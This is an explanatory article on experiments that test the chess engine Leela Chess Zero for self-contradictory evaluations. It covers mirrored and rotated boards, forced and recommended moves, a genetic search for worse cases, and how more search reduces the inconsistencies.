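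The commenter retracted only the part of the objection about playing strength. The commenter had also argued that Leela's evaluations become precise only with many more nodes. In one of the published mirrored pairs, the commenter's own copy of Leela found the winning move in both versions after about 12,000 nodes, 30 times the experiment's budget of 400. Even if 400 nodes is enough to beat people, extra search might still remove contradictions in general.

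### Repetitions on newer networks

No published study appears to have repeated the experiment on a newer Leela network. When Hu and colleagues reviewed similar work in December 2025, they cited the 2023 experiment for Leela. The only later replication they named, by Martin and colleagues, tested Stockfish. In Hu and colleagues' own rotation test, the best of six language models gave evaluations within 300 centipawns (three pawns) of each other for only 10.6% of the 500 pairs.

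The little evidence about other Leela networks is informal. The commenter who questioned Leela's strength also tried some of the published failures on their own copy of Leela. On one pawnless position, it preferred the right moves from the start, and within 125 nodes it gave them a high chance of winning. The commenter was surprised that two fairly recent versions differed so much.

The author replied that a pair of positions that reveals an inconsistency in one version may not reveal one in another. Early trials had suggested that overall results would be similar on other versions, but the author gave no figures. A network can avoid every published failure and still have the same violation rate, because it may fail on different positions.

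The rates in the table therefore describe T807785 at 400 nodes, as measured in 2023. No comparable figures exist for BT4, the transformer that Leela has since used in tournaments. Fluri and colleagues released their positions with Leela's scores, so anyone with a newer network could run it on the same positions and compare the results.

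## How severe were the worst contradictions?

A violation rate measures how often pairs of evaluations disagreed by more than a threshold. Judging how bad the disagreements were requires knowing what a gap of a given size would mean to someone using the engine.

### What a gap means for a player

A player can convert an evaluation into an expected score, the share of the available points that they should collect when a win counts 1 and a draw counts half. The expected score is w + d/2. Since w = (q + 1 - d) / 2, the draw probability cancels:

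expected score = (q + 1) / 2

An evaluation of 0.2 therefore means an expected score of 60%, whatever the probability of a draw, d. A difference between two evaluations always means a difference half as large in expected score, but the effect on the chance of winning depends on d.

| Evaluation difference | Change in expected score | Points over ten games | Equivalent rating advantage, starting from a level position |
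|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2.5 percentage points | 0.25 | 17 Elo |
| 0.25 | 12.5 percentage points | 1.25 | 89 Elo |
| 0.5 | 25 percentage points | 2.5 | 191 Elo |
| 1.0 | 50 percentage points | 5 | No finite number |

Evaluations of 0.00 and 0.05 both describe a level game, and they would lead to the same decisions.

A difference of about 0.25 can change a decision. A draw is worth 0, so a player who is offered one should decline if the evaluation is positive and accept if it is negative. If Leela evaluates a position at 0.13 and its mirror image at -0.13, the player should decline in one case and accept in the other, even though the positions are equivalent. The same gap matters much less when one player is clearly winning. With evaluations of 0.70 and 0.95, the player would decline the draw either way.

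If two evaluations differ by 0.5, one may correspond to a level game and the other to a game that the player wins half the time and never loses. A difference of 1.0 is the gap between a certain draw and a certain win, or between expected scores of 25% and 75%.

The gap also sets a minimum for the engine's error. If two evaluations should match but differ by 1.0, at least one of them must be wrong by 0.5 or more.

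### The four boards

In the October 2023 version of their paper, Fluri and colleagues illustrate each check with one striking violation by Leela's network T807785.

| Check | Where the position came from | Change in the estimated chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| Board transformation (rotation) | Generated at random | 1% to 71% for White, in the June version |
| Position mirroring | Master game | At most 69 percentage points |
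| Forced move | Master game | "Drastic", with no figure in the text |
| Recommended move (Re8) | Master game | 68% to 0% for Black |

#### The rotated board

According to the June version, White's chance of winning was 1% on one board and 71% on the same board rotated. A 1% chance of winning corresponds to an evaluation between about -0.98, if White almost certainly loses, and about 0.01, if the game is almost certainly a draw. A 71% chance corresponds to an evaluation between 0.42 and 0.71, depending on how the other 29% divides between losses and draws. The two evaluations therefore differed by at least 0.41 and could have differed by as much as 1.69.

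In October, Fluri and colleagues reported a change of "up to 69%" for the rotated and mirrored boards together, slightly less than the 70 points they reported in June. They had probably rerun the experiment or chosen a different board, since the October version also has slightly different engine settings and violation rates.

#### The mirrored board

One mirrored pair comes from an ordinary middlegame with pawns on the board, a position a player could easily reach. In the October results, none of the 400,000 mirrored pairs differed in evaluation by more than 0.75, or 37.5 percentage points of expected score, so the difference for this pair can be no larger.

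In one of the authors' published mirrored pairs, the winning move was a rook move along the h-file, according to the chess player who commented on their online summary. The rook goes to h4 in one version and h5 in the other because mirroring exchanges the fourth and fifth ranks. A person who saw the two boards side by side would recognise the same idea in both.

#### The forced move

In the forced-move example, Leela's estimate of the winning chance changed sharply when the player made the only legal move, even though that move could not have made the position better or worse.

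The most extreme forced-move results differ between the two versions of the paper. In the June version, no forced move produced an evaluation difference above 1.0. In the October version, Fluri and colleagues gave a rate below 0.01%. They write 0% when they found no cases, so at least one but fewer than 40 of the 400,000 positions had a difference above 1.0.

#### The recommended move Re8

In the last example, Leela advised Black to move a rook to e8 and estimated Black's chance of winning at 68%. After the move, its estimate fell to 0%. Fluri and colleagues describe Re8 as a blunder that gives White a chance to checkmate. The position came from a master game, but the master may not have played Re8.

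A quiet rook move can lose at once if the rook was guarding something important. The position below is a simplified illustration, not the published board.

```
   Black to move
8  . . . . . r k .
7  p . . . . p p p
6  . . . . . . . .
5  . . . . . . . .
4  . . B . . . . .
3  . . . . . Q . P
2  . q . . . P P K
1  . . . . . . . .
   a b c d e f g h
```

Black has a rook against a bishop and an extra pawn. White's queen and bishop both attack the pawn on f7, but the rook on f8 protects it. If White takes the pawn now, the rook captures the queen. Moving the rook to e8 looks natural because it takes control of an open file, but it leaves f7 without enough protection:

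1. White's queen takes the pawn on f7 and gives check. Black's king cannot capture it, because the bishop on c4 protects it.
2. The king's only legal move is to h8.
3. The queen takes the rook on e8. This is checkmate, since the king has no free square and no black piece can block the check or capture the queen.

Re8 takes Black from a better position to a lost one. An engine evaluating the position before Re8 can see this only if it finds White's queen capture, which looks like a mistake unless one notices that the rook has left f8.

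The search budget probably explains how Leela could recommend a move and then reject it. Before the move, it divides its 400 nodes among all of Black's moves and the replies to each. After the move, all 400 nodes go to White's replies and what follows them. If the network rates the winning reply as unlikely, that reply may get few or no nodes in the first search but enough in the second to show that it wins.

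The winning chances alone do not determine the evaluation difference. Black's evaluation was between 0.36 and 0.68 with a 68% chance of winning, and between -1 and 0 with a 0% chance. Leela gives exactly -1 only when it has found a forced checkmate. If the second search found one, the evaluation difference was between 1.36 and 1.68, among the largest in the experiment.

The paper's online summary includes another recommended move that went wrong, a bishop move to f4. When the same commenter tried it on their own copy of Leela, a shallow search estimated the move's winning chance at about 81%, but with a little more search it was no longer among the engine's top few choices.

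### A genetic algorithm for finding worse boards

The rates above come from sampling positions at random, which is a slow way to find rare errors. For board transformations, Fluri and colleagues also used a genetic algorithm, which starts with random candidates and repeatedly selects, combines and alters the best ones. It needs only the engine's evaluations, not access to the network's internals.

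This experiment used a simpler check. Each board was compared only with its own 180-degree rotation, and the score to maximise was the difference between the two evaluations. If Leela gave 0.10 for a board and 0.55 for its rotation, the board's score was 0.45. The search budget was 1,600 nodes, four times the default.

The algorithm worked as follows:

1. It generated 1,000 random boards of the same kind as in the main transformation check.
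2. Leela evaluated each board and its rotation, which gave each board a score.
3. The algorithm chose parents for the next generation by tournament selection, which draws a group of boards at random and keeps the one with the highest score. The groups contained 10% of the population.
4. It paired boards at random and exchanged pieces between them. If both players had a knight on one board and both had a bishop on the other, it could swap the two knights for the two bishops.
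5. It altered each board slightly, using one rule picked at random. It could flip or rotate the board, move a piece to another empty square, play a legal move that captured nothing, change the player to move, or replace one kind of piece with another for both players.
6. It repeated steps 2 to 5 for 20 generations, or until a stopping rule ended the cycle early. It then started again with 1,000 new boards, until it had analysed 50,000 boards in total.

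None of these changes adds a pawn or gives one side more material, so the rotation check remains valid for every new board.

Selection is strong because a random group of 100 out of 1,000 boards has about a 65% chance of including at least one of the ten best. Most parents therefore come from a very small part of the population, and their descendants soon make up much of it. A full cycle covers about 20,000 boards, so 50,000 boards amount to only two and a half cycles, or somewhat more if some stopped early.

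### What the algorithm found

Genetic algorithms can give different results on each run, so Fluri and colleagues ran theirs three times and compared the results with a random search of the same size. The table lists the October 2023 violation rates for T807785 at 1,600 nodes, with approximate numbers of boards out of 50,000.

| Threshold | Random search | Genetic, run 1 | Genetic, run 2 | Genetic, run 3 |
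|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 15.0% (7,500) | 8.9% (4,450) | 8.8% (4,400) | 8.5% (4,250) |
| 0.1 | 3.8% (1,900) | 3.7% (1,850) | 3.8% (1,900) | 3.7% (1,850) |
| 0.25 | 0.4% (200) | 1.0% (500) | 1.2% (600) | 0.9% (450) |
| 0.5 | 0.05% (25) | 0.2% (100) | 0.5% (250) | 0.3% (150) |
| 0.75 | 0.01% (5) | 0.09% (45) | 0.2% (100) | 0.08% (40) |
| 1.0 | 0% (0) | 0% (0) | <0.01% (1) | 0% (0) |

The genetic algorithm found fewer mild violations than random search but a larger number of severe ones. At a threshold of 0.05, it found a little over half as many violations as random search, and at 0.1 the two methods were level. At 0.25 it found two to three times as many, and its advantage grew at higher thresholds. The second run also found one difference above 1.0, while random search found none that large at this budget.

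The paper reports a gain of "up to 9×", which compares 45 boards in the first run with 5 from random search at a threshold of 0.75. This ratio is uncertain because the random-search count is so small. A new random search of 50,000 boards could plausibly find anywhere from 2 to 12, which would put the gain anywhere from about 4-fold to more than 20-fold. The second run found 20 times as many boards as random search at this threshold. The ratios at 0.5 are steadier because random search found 25 boards. The three runs found 4, 10 and 6 times as many.

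The algorithm may also have counted one weakness many times. A slightly altered copy of a board that produces a large contradiction is likely to produce one too, and the algorithm counts the copy as a new board. One of the alterations, a 180-degree rotation, turns a board into the one it was just compared with, so the new pair is the old pair in reverse and has the same score. The published description includes no step that removes such duplicates. The 45 boards in the first run could therefore represent far fewer than 45 separate errors, whereas random boards are unlikely to resemble each other closely.

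### Why the first version reported a 40-fold gain

The first version of the paper, from June 2023, gave the gain as 40-fold, and the authors repeated the figure in their later online summary. Fluri and colleagues posted the first version on 16 June and the revised one on 19 October. The genetic algorithm's results changed much less between the two than the random results it was compared with:

| Threshold | Random, June | Random, October | Genetic, June | Genetic, October (run 1) |
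|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3.7% | 15.0% | 9.3% | 8.9% |
| 0.1 | 1.0% | 3.8% | 4.1% | 3.7% |
| 0.25 | 0.08% | 0.4% | 1.2% | 1.0% |
| 0.5 | 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| 0.75 | <0.01% | 0.01% | 0.2% | 0.09% |

The 40-fold gain came from the 0.5 threshold, where the genetic algorithm found 0.4% (200 boards) and random search found 0.01% (5 boards). The June figure was therefore based on as small a count as the October figure.

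The rates for random search rose about four- or fivefold between June and October. The small changes in settings cannot explain the increase, because the violation rate for board transformations at 400 nodes and a threshold of 0.05 rose only from 19.1% to 20.2%.

The two versions most likely differ because they counted different things. The June random search may have compared each board only with its 180-degree rotation, as the genetic algorithm did, while the October search recorded the largest difference over all seven transformations. The extra comparisons would raise the rate for random boards. The increase would be less than sevenfold, because a board that fails one comparison is likely to fail others.

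The drop in rates between 400 and 1,600 nodes supports this. At a threshold of 0.05, the June rate fell from 19.1% to 3.7%, while the October rate fell only from 20.2% to 15.0%. The recommended-move rate roughly halved over the same range in both versions. The fivefold drop in the June rate is surprisingly large for extra search alone, but it makes sense if the 400-node figure covered seven transformations and the 1,600-node figure covered one. Fluri and colleagues describe the baseline only as a random search over the same number of boards, so settling the question would require checking their published code.

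If the explanation is right, the genetic algorithm's shortage of mild violations in October came from the extra chances that the random boards had. The June comparison was then the fairer test, because both methods had one chance per board. In June, the genetic algorithm found more violations at every threshold from 0.05, where it found 2.5 times as many, to 0.75. Neither method found a difference above 1.0. The best-supported June figure is at 0.25, where the algorithm found about 600 boards against 40, a 15-fold gain. The October comparison would also understate the algorithm's efficiency, because a random board with seven transformations needs eight searches and a board in the genetic algorithm needs two.

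Fluri and colleagues used the algorithm only on pawnless boards with eight pieces, so the severe violations it found are in positions that players almost never reach. Applying it to positions from master games would be harder, because a few random changes can turn such a position into one that no strong player would reach.

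## Why does Leela pass some checks far more often than others?

In the June 2023 results for T807785, the evaluation difference exceeded 0.05 for 0.4% of mirrored positions, 7.1% of forced moves, and between 19% and 20% of board transformations and recommended moves. Because Fluri and colleagues made the engine deterministic, two evaluations in a pair can differ only if the network receives different inputs for the two positions, or if the two searches distribute their nodes differently and take the evaluation from different parts of the tree.

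The project's documentation and open code show which of these changes in each check. Explaining the measured rates by the design is mostly inference, because Fluri and colleagues ran no experiment that isolates a cause for Leela.

### What the network receives

Leela's classic input consists of 112 planes, each an 8×8 grid with one number per square. *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022) points to the source file encoder.cc for the details. The code of lczerolens, an independent Python library for analysing Leela's networks, rebuilds the same planes:

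| Planes | Contents | After position mirroring | After a rotation or reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | Pieces of the player to move, one plane per type | Same | Different |
| 6–11 | Pieces of the opponent, one plane per type | Same | Different |
| 12 | Whether the position has occurred before | Same | Same |
| 13–103 | The same 13 planes for each of the seven previous positions | Same | Empty, or copies of the current board |
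| 104–107 | Castling rights of the player to move and of the opponent | Same | Same (no rights) |
| 108 | Whether Black is to move | Different | Same |
| 109 | Half-moves since the last capture or pawn move | Same | Same |
| 110–111 | All zeros and all ones | Same | Same |

The planes separate the pieces of the player to move from those of the opponent, whatever their colours. When Black is to move, the code also reverses the order of the ranks, so the player to move always plays up the board. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, the engine's own board also stores "own" and "opponent" pieces, with a flag that records whether the board is flipped.

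Descriptions of this input disagree about the castling planes. *UniMaia* (2026), which builds a model of human play on top of Leela's networks, labels them as White's and Black's. If those labels were literal, mirroring would also change the castling planes in many positions. The lczerolens code assigns the planes to the player to move and the opponent, which fits the rest of the encoding, so *UniMaia*'s labels are probably shorthand.

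### Position mirroring: one plane in 112

In Leela's code, the encoding undoes every effect of mirroring a position except the change in plane 108, which switches between all zeros and all ones. The other 111 planes are identical, provided that the tester treats the game history the same way for both versions.

The way the board is flipped also matters. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) reports that AlphaZero's encoding rotates Black's board by a half turn, flipping it both horizontally and vertically. With that encoding, a mirrored position would reach the network reflected left to right, with the kings' starting squares on the d-file. Leela flips only the ranks, so each piece stays on its file and the mirrored position gives the same input as the original.

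The low violation rate is therefore unsurprising, but the remaining violations need an explanation. Plane 108 carries no information about a position's true value, because the other planes already describe the position from the side of the player to move, but it can still affect the network's output. Leela learned from complete games, in which White moves first and scores slightly better than Black. Where the network cannot judge a position precisely, the colour of the player to move is a weak hint about the likely result, and the network may have learned to use this hint. This is an inference, and nobody appears to have measured how much T807785's output depends on the plane.

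The search can then turn a tiny difference into a large one. At each step it follows the move with the highest score, so if two moves score 0.4201 and 0.4199, a change of 0.0003 in one estimate can send the simulation down a different branch, and the two trees then contain different positions. Rounding may also change the result of such near ties, since Fluri and colleagues ran the network with 16-bit numbers, which keep only about three significant digits. A few mirrored pairs out of 400,000 could differ by more than 0.5 this way, if one search found a decisive move that the other missed.

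Encoding the board from the mover's side does not guarantee that an engine will pass this check. Stockfish's network also scores a position for the player about to move, as cp4space's *The neural network of the Stockfish chess engine* (2021) describes, yet Stockfish failed the check much more often than Leela, possibly in part because its move search order depends on colour.

### Board transformations: eight unrelated inputs

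Rotating a board changes the planes that hold the pieces, and nothing in Leela's design converts them back. This omission goes back to AlphaZero. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) explain in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* that AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor for Go, used the symmetry of the Go board in both training and search. The training program made eight versions of every position, one for each orientation, and the search randomly rotated or reflected the position before each network evaluation so that errors tied to one orientation would average out.

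AlphaZero does neither, because pawns and castling break the symmetry in chess. Leela follows AlphaZero's design, and the documentation of its convolutional networks lists no layer that would restore the symmetry.

The convolutional layers in those networks are one reason the outputs differ. Each layer applies filters of 3×3 weights, which combine each square with its eight neighbours. A filter uses the same nine weights everywhere on the board, but the weights can differ from each other. If a filter gives a large weight to the square in front of a piece and a small one to the square behind it, rotating the board by 180° swaps the two squares and changes the result.

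The value head, which produces the evaluation, depends even more on the exact squares. It takes 32 numbers for each of the 64 squares, or 2,048 in all, and connects each number to each of 128 units through a separate weight, for a total of 262,144 weights. A rook on a1 therefore affects the evaluation through different weights from a rook on h8. The policy has 1,858 outputs, each for a move between two particular squares. In the earlier example of a king and rook against a king, Rh8 and Ra1 are the same mate on differently turned boards, but the network rates them through separate outputs.

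Such a network can learn to treat the eight boards alike, but only as far as its training games reward it for doing so. Positions without pawns are rare in full games and usually come near the end, with few pieces left. The test boards had eight pieces on random squares. The network had probably seen few positions like them, so its errors were probably larger than in a normal middlegame. Because the pieces were placed randomly, the original board was, on average, no more familiar than its seven transformed versions, so its evaluation can't be assumed to be accurate.

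The documented lack of any symmetry makes violations possible, and the unfamiliar boards probably make them so common. How much each contributes is unknown.

### Forced moves: an average before, a best reply after

A 400-node search that starts just before a forced move uses one node on the starting position and 399 on the position after the move and its continuations. A search that starts after the move uses all 400 there. If the network received the same inputs in both searches, they would build almost the same tree, because the earlier search has no other move to explore.

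The two evaluations would still differ, because they come from different places in that tree. Before the forced move, the evaluation is the average for the only legal move, which includes every reply the search tried. After the move, it is the average for the best reply alone. This follows from Leela's documented design.

In the five-simulation example from the first section, the best move, B, averaged 0.20, while all five simulations together averaged 0.04. Suppose that position arises after a forced move, and that the network's own estimate of it is also 0.04. A search from the position reports 0.20 for the player to move, which is -0.20 for the player who made the forced move. A search from one half-move earlier reports the overall average with the sign reversed, which is -0.04 for that same player. The two evaluations differ by 0.16, although every network estimate was the same in both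 searches.

With 400 nodes the effect is usually smaller, because most simulations go to the best reply and the average ends up close to it. It can become large when the search finds a strong reply late. Say the opponent has a winning reply worth 0.9 and a harmless one worth 0:

| Visits to the winning reply | Visits to the harmless reply | Average of all visits | Evaluation from the best reply | Difference |
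|---|---|---|---|---|
| 190 | 210 | 0.43 | 0 | 0.43 |
| 210 | 190 | 0.47 | 0.9 | 0.43 |

The average rises smoothly as the winning reply gets more visits, but the evaluation after the move jumps from 0 to 0.9 when that reply takes the lead. A position near the jump fails the check by a wide margin in either direction.

The measured failure rates fit a small, frequent offset with rare large exceptions. When the threshold was raised from 0.05 to 0.1, the June 2023 failure rate for T807785 fell 35-fold for forced moves, but only about eightfold for recommended moves and threefold for board transformations. This comparison is only suggestive because the checks used different positions.

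The inputs may also differ, depending on how a tester supplies the position. If the engine receives only the position after the move, its search has no earlier boards to put in planes 13 to 103. A search that starts before the move has one, the position in which the move was forced. The inputs therefore differ for the position after the forced move and for positions up to six half-moves beyond it. Deeper in the tree, both searches have seven real previous boards.

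Leela has several ways to fill in missing previous boards, according to a reply in *Input planes for neural network* (2020), a thread on the project's forum. The lczerolens code offers two of them, empty planes and repeated copies of the oldest available board. Training games rarely contain either input outside the opening. The previous boards can also carry information missing from the rest of the input, such as the right to capture en passant. No classic plane marks this right, so the network can recognise it only by comparing the current board with the one before it.

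Fluri and colleagues' description of the experiment doesn't specify whether the engine received the game's moves or only the position. If they passed on the moves, or if the engine filled in the missing earlier boards well, the board history explains little of the difference in pass rates. The fifty-move counter in plane 109 causes no difference as long as the tester carries it over from one position to the next.

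Search settings that apply only to the position where a search starts are an unlikely cause. One such setting is the random noise that AlphaZero adds to its move preferences there during training to make it explore. This noise would affect the forced move in one search and the replies in the other, but it would also make results change from run to run, and Fluri and colleagues report a deterministic setup. None of the options they list as changed applies only to the position where a search starts.

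### Recommended moves: the highest estimate tends to be too high

The recommended-move check has the same mismatch between an average and a best reply. The search after the move also gets a fresh 400 nodes, so it can find a refutation that the first search missed, as probably happened with the rook move to e8.

The other cause is selection. Leela recommends a move because its estimate came out well, and estimates come out well partly by luck. Suppose a player has several moves with a true value of 0, and the search's estimate for each is either +0.1 or -0.1, with equal chances and independently of the others. If the engine picks the move with the highest estimate, the result depends on the number of moves:

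| Equally good moves | Chance that the highest estimate is +0.1 | Average of the highest estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0 |
| 2 | 75% | 0.05 |
| 3 | 87.5% | 0.075 |
| 5 | 96.9% | 0.094 |

With three moves, for example, the highest estimate is -0.1 only if all three estimates are -0.1, which has a 1/8 chance. The highest estimate therefore averages 7/8 · 0.1 - 1/8 · 0.1 = 0.075. Each estimate is right on average, but the engine selects the highest one, which is too high on average.

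The same thing happens after the move, in favour of the opponent. If the opponent also has three equally good replies, the new evaluation averages +0.075 for the opponent, or -0.075 for the player who moved. On average, that player's evaluation falls by 0.15 even though the position's true value has not changed. A forced move offers only one option, so the search before it has no selection effect. This difference probably explains part of the gap between the rates for recommended and forced moves.

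The real effect must be smaller than in the example. Leela chooses the move with the most visits, not the highest average, and a move that starts with a lucky estimate attracts more simulations, which tend to correct it. The errors of similar positions are also related, so they differ from each other less than independent errors would. Similarly, Silver and colleagues argue that averaging across the search tree lets the network's errors partly cancel, while a search that takes the best value at each step passes the largest errors up to the starting position.

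If this account is right, evaluations should usually fall for the player who makes the recommended move. The evaluations Leela reports before and after the move should then add up to more than 0 in well over half of the pairs. Fluri and colleagues' tables give only absolute differences, which do not show the direction of the change. The evaluation does fall in their Re8 example, but they selected it because it was striking. Anyone could count the signs using the scores they released with the paper.

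### Putting every board in one standard orientation

Leela could avoid contradictions between rotated boards by turning each board to the same orientation before the network evaluates it. The eight orientations come from three operations, each used or not used: a left-right flip, a top-bottom flip and a reflection across a diagonal. *Leapfrog*, a web page on symmetry in chess programming, derives them in this way. A program can choose the standard orientation from the position of the king of the player to move:

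1. If the king stands on files e to h, flip the board left to right.
2. If the king now stands on ranks 5 to 8, flip the board top to bottom.
3. If the king now stands above the diagonal from a1 to h8, reflect the board across that diagonal.

The king always ends up on one of ten squares in a triangle with corners a1, d1 and d4. If it lands on the diagonal from a1 to d4, the program has to use another piece to decide whether to make the last reflection. For example, if White has a king on b6 and a rook on h1, and Black's king is on a8, step 1 changes nothing. Step 2 moves the pieces to b3, h8 and a1, and step 3 moves White's king to c2. Rotating the original board by 180 degrees puts White's king on g3, the rook on a8 and Black's king on h1, and the same steps again lead to c2, h8 and a1. The network would get the same input for both boards and return the same evaluation.

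Like the board transformations themselves, the steps apply in full only to positions without pawns and castling rights.

Leela Chess Zero's *lc0 v0.25 has been released* (2020) lists a new input format, type 3, "allowing board flips and rotations", with support in the encoder, the training data and the search. Fluri and colleagues used the later release 0.29, but a network works only with the input format it was trained on, and the 2023 results indicate that T807785 did not use type 3. Evaluations differed by more than 0.1 on 6.2% of the pawnless boards, which would be very unlikely if all eight versions of a board had produced the same input.

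The conversion takes almost no computing time, but it requires a network trained on the converted boards. It also means that a small move can change the whole input. When a king steps from d1 to e1 in a position without castling rights, the input board is reflected, and the network has to learn that the positions before and after the move are closely related. The engine also has to convert the move preferences back to the real board. Searches could still differ slightly if the engine breaks ties by the order of its move list.

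Smaller engines use the left-right flip to improve accuracy. In *Devlog of Leorik*, a chess engine's development log, lithander argues that a flipped position should get a similar evaluation, but that the type of network common in such engines has no built-in way to represent this. Leorik 3.2 had two big improvements, one of which was a set of network changes that included the flip.

### Averaging and symmetric networks

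Another solution is to evaluate all eight versions of a board and use the mean. The mean is the same for every starting version, so the evaluations agree exactly. But each node then takes eight network evaluations, so a budget of 400 evaluations covers only 50 positions. A position with pawns and no castling rights takes two evaluations, because only the left-right flip is valid. AlphaGo Zero's method of picking one orientation at random needs no extra evaluations per node. It reduces errors but doesn't make two searches agree exactly, and repeated runs may give different evaluations.

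Training on transformed copies of each position, as AlphaGo Zero also did, requires no extra computation during play. It encourages equal evaluations but does not guarantee them. For chess, the training program could add the seven other versions only for positions without pawns or castling rights, which are a small part of the games. Leela's documented design includes neither method.

A network can also have the symmetry built into its layers. The simplest way is to make every filter symmetric under rotation and reflection. A 3×3 filter then has only three free weights, for the centre, the four sides and the four corners, and cannot distinguish the square in front from the square behind. Better designs keep all nine weights and apply each filter in all eight orientations, which preserves directional information but multiplies the computation for the same number of weights. Either way, a network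 that must give every rotation of a board the same evaluation cannot evaluate normal chess positions correctly, because it cannot tell which way the pawns move. Leela would need a separate network for pawnless positions, or one that enforces the symmetry only when there are no pawns.

Later Leela networks have a partly symmetric description of the board. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) describes a transformer version whose input includes a 64×64 table marking, for each pair of squares, whether any piece could move from one to the other. Rotating or reflecting the board leaves these relations unchanged, since queens and knights can move in every direction. Jenner and colleagues found that the network also learned parts that follow the moves of particular pieces, with 22 for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. But the learned weights that process the table can still treat each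 square differently, so the table doesn't guarantee equal evaluations. A transformer may fail the rotation check less often than T807785, but this is untested.

Exact agreement between mirrored positions would be much easier to achieve by retraining Leela with plane 108 removed or always set to zero. A mirrored pair would then produce identical inputs throughout the search, so any error in one evaluation would appear unchanged in the other. In standard chess, the plane does not affect a position's true value. It would matter in Armageddon games, where a draw counts as a win for Black, and the input format has changed over the years partly to handle such variants.

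## Does more search remove the contradictions?

Fluri and colleagues tested how letting Leela search longer affects the recommended-move check. Violations became rarer with nearly every increase in nodes, and the largest ones disappeared from the sample. Mild ones remained common. At 3,200 nodes, eight times the default, 6.5% of the positions still had an evaluation difference above 0.05.

The table gives the violation rates for T807785 from the October 2023 version of the paper. The 400-node column matches the recommended-move rates in the main October results, so the comparison probably used the same 400,000 master-game positions at every node count.

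| Threshold | 1 node | 100 nodes | 200 nodes | 400 nodes | 800 nodes | 1,600 nodes | 3,200 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 53.9% | 31.5% | 26.8% | 19.5% | 12.8% | 10.5% | 6.5% |
| 0.1 | 32.9% | 7.7% | 4.7% | 2.6% | 1.5% | 1.0% | 0.5% |
| 0.25 | 11.2% | 0.5% | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.06% | 0.03% |
| 0.5 | 3.2% | 0.07% | 0.04% | 0.03% | 0.02% | <0.01% | <0.01% |
| 0.75 | 1.2% | 0.03% | 0.02% | 0.01% | <0.01% | 0% | 0% |
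| 1.0 | 0.5% | 0.01% | <0.01% | <0.01% | <0.01% | 0% | 0% |

With one node, Leela does no search and relies on the network alone. More than half of the positions then have an evaluation difference above 0.05, the lowest threshold, and one in 200 has a difference above 1.0. The first hundred nodes remove most of the severe cases. The share of positions with a difference above 0.5 falls from 3.2% to 0.07%, while the share above 0.05 falls by less than half.

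### The power of the node count

Fluri and colleagues also plotted these rates on logarithmic axes, where every tenfold increase takes up the same distance. They report that the points then lie almost on a straight line at every threshold, apart from the single-node case. A straight line on such a plot means that the violation rate falls as a power of the node count:

violation rate ≈ A / Nᵖ

Here N is the number of nodes, and A and p are constants for a given threshold. Taking logarithms gives log(rate) ≈ log A - p · log N, so p is the steepness of the line on a log-log plot. If p is 1, doubling the nodes halves the rate. If p is 0.5, halving the rate takes four times as many nodes.

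Fluri and colleagues do not give values for p, but two columns of the table are enough to estimate it. At a threshold of 0.05, the rate fell from 19.5% at 400 nodes to 6.5% at 3,200. That is a threefold drop for eight times the search, so p = log 3 / log 8, or about 0.53. The same calculation works at two more thresholds:

| Threshold | Drop from 400 to 3,200 nodes | Power p | Search needed to halve the rate | Search needed to cut it tenfold |
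|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3.0 times | 0.53 | 3.7 times as much | 78 times as much |
| 0.1 | 5.2 times | 0.79 | 2.4 times as much | 18 times as much |
| 0.25 | 6.7 times | 0.91 | 2.1 times as much | 12 times as much |

Fluri and colleagues conclude that extra search improves consistency "but slowly". That describes the 0.05 threshold well, but at 0.25 the rate falls quickly, almost in proportion to the increase in search. A difference is also least likely to be an error at the 0.05 threshold.

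In a comment on the online summary, one author wrote that two doublings of search halved the rate of inconsistency, which would make the rate inversely proportional to the square root of the node count. This matches only the lowest threshold. From 400 to 1,600 nodes, the rate above 0.05 fell from 19.5% to 10.5%, while the rate above 0.1 fell to less than two fifths of its starting value and the rate above 0.25 fell to less than a third. The author did not see how to derive predictions about consistency from the standard results on scaling in board games.

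The decline is also less regular than a single power law implies. At the 0.05 threshold, the five doublings from 100 to 3,200 nodes cut the rate by 15%, 27%, 34%, 18% and 38%. If the sample had 400,000 positions, chance would move a rate of 10.5% by only about 0.1 percentage points, so chance would not explain the unevenness. Estimating p from 100 nodes instead of 400 lowers it to 0.46 at the 0.05 threshold and 0.81 at 0.25.

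### What the extra nodes do

The table also shows how fast the differences shrink with more search. The share of positions with a difference above 0.5 at 400 nodes was 0.03%, the same as the share above 0.25 at 3,200 nodes, so eight times the search roughly halved the large differences. Similarly, 0.5% of positions exceeded 0.25 at 100 nodes and 0.5% exceeded 0.1 at 3,200, so 32 times the search shrank the differences by a factor of 2.5.

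If the network's errors in different positions were independent, the error of the averaged evaluation would shrink with the square root of the number of estimates, falling by a factor of 2.8 for eight times the search and 5.7 for 32 times. The observed decline is slower, as one would expect if neighbouring positions in the tree share the same errors.

Extra nodes also bring in moves that a smaller search ignores. Under the selection rule from the first section, an unvisited move scores its starting value plus c · P · √N, where P is the network's preference for it and N counts the simulations that have reached the position. Suppose a refutation starts 0.2 below the leading move, and let c be 2. Leela Chess Zero's record of its tournament settings has values between about 1.6 and 2.9. The search first tries the refutation when 2 · P · √N exceeds 0.2:

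| Network's preference for the refutation | Visits to the position before the search first tries it |
|---|---|
| 5% | 4 |
| 0.5% | 400 |
| 0.1% | 10,000 |
| 0.01% | 1,000,000 |

If the network's preference for a refutation is ten times lower, the search needs a hundred times as many visits to find it. Those visits must occur at the position where the refutation is available, which may be several moves deep and receive only a small part of the budget. No budget therefore eliminates the problem. Each increase uncovers refutations that the network underrated a little more badly, and how many remain depends on how often the network misjudges moves that badly.

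### The pair that 12,000 nodes settled

The chess player who argued that precise evaluations need far more nodes cited the mirrored pair of positions in which a rook move to h4 or h5 wins. The player's copy of Leela rated the move as clearly winning on both boards after roughly 12,000 nodes. That took a few seconds on a consumer graphics card, and the player thought the hardware used in the study might take less than one second.

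In the simplified calculation above, a search of 400 visits can try a move with a preference of 0.5%, and a search of 12,000 visits can try one with a preference of about 0.09%. It is unknown whether the rook move's preference was that low, but more nodes should fix errors in which a short search overlooks a winning move. Once both searches have found the win, both evaluations move towards 1 and the difference between them shrinks.

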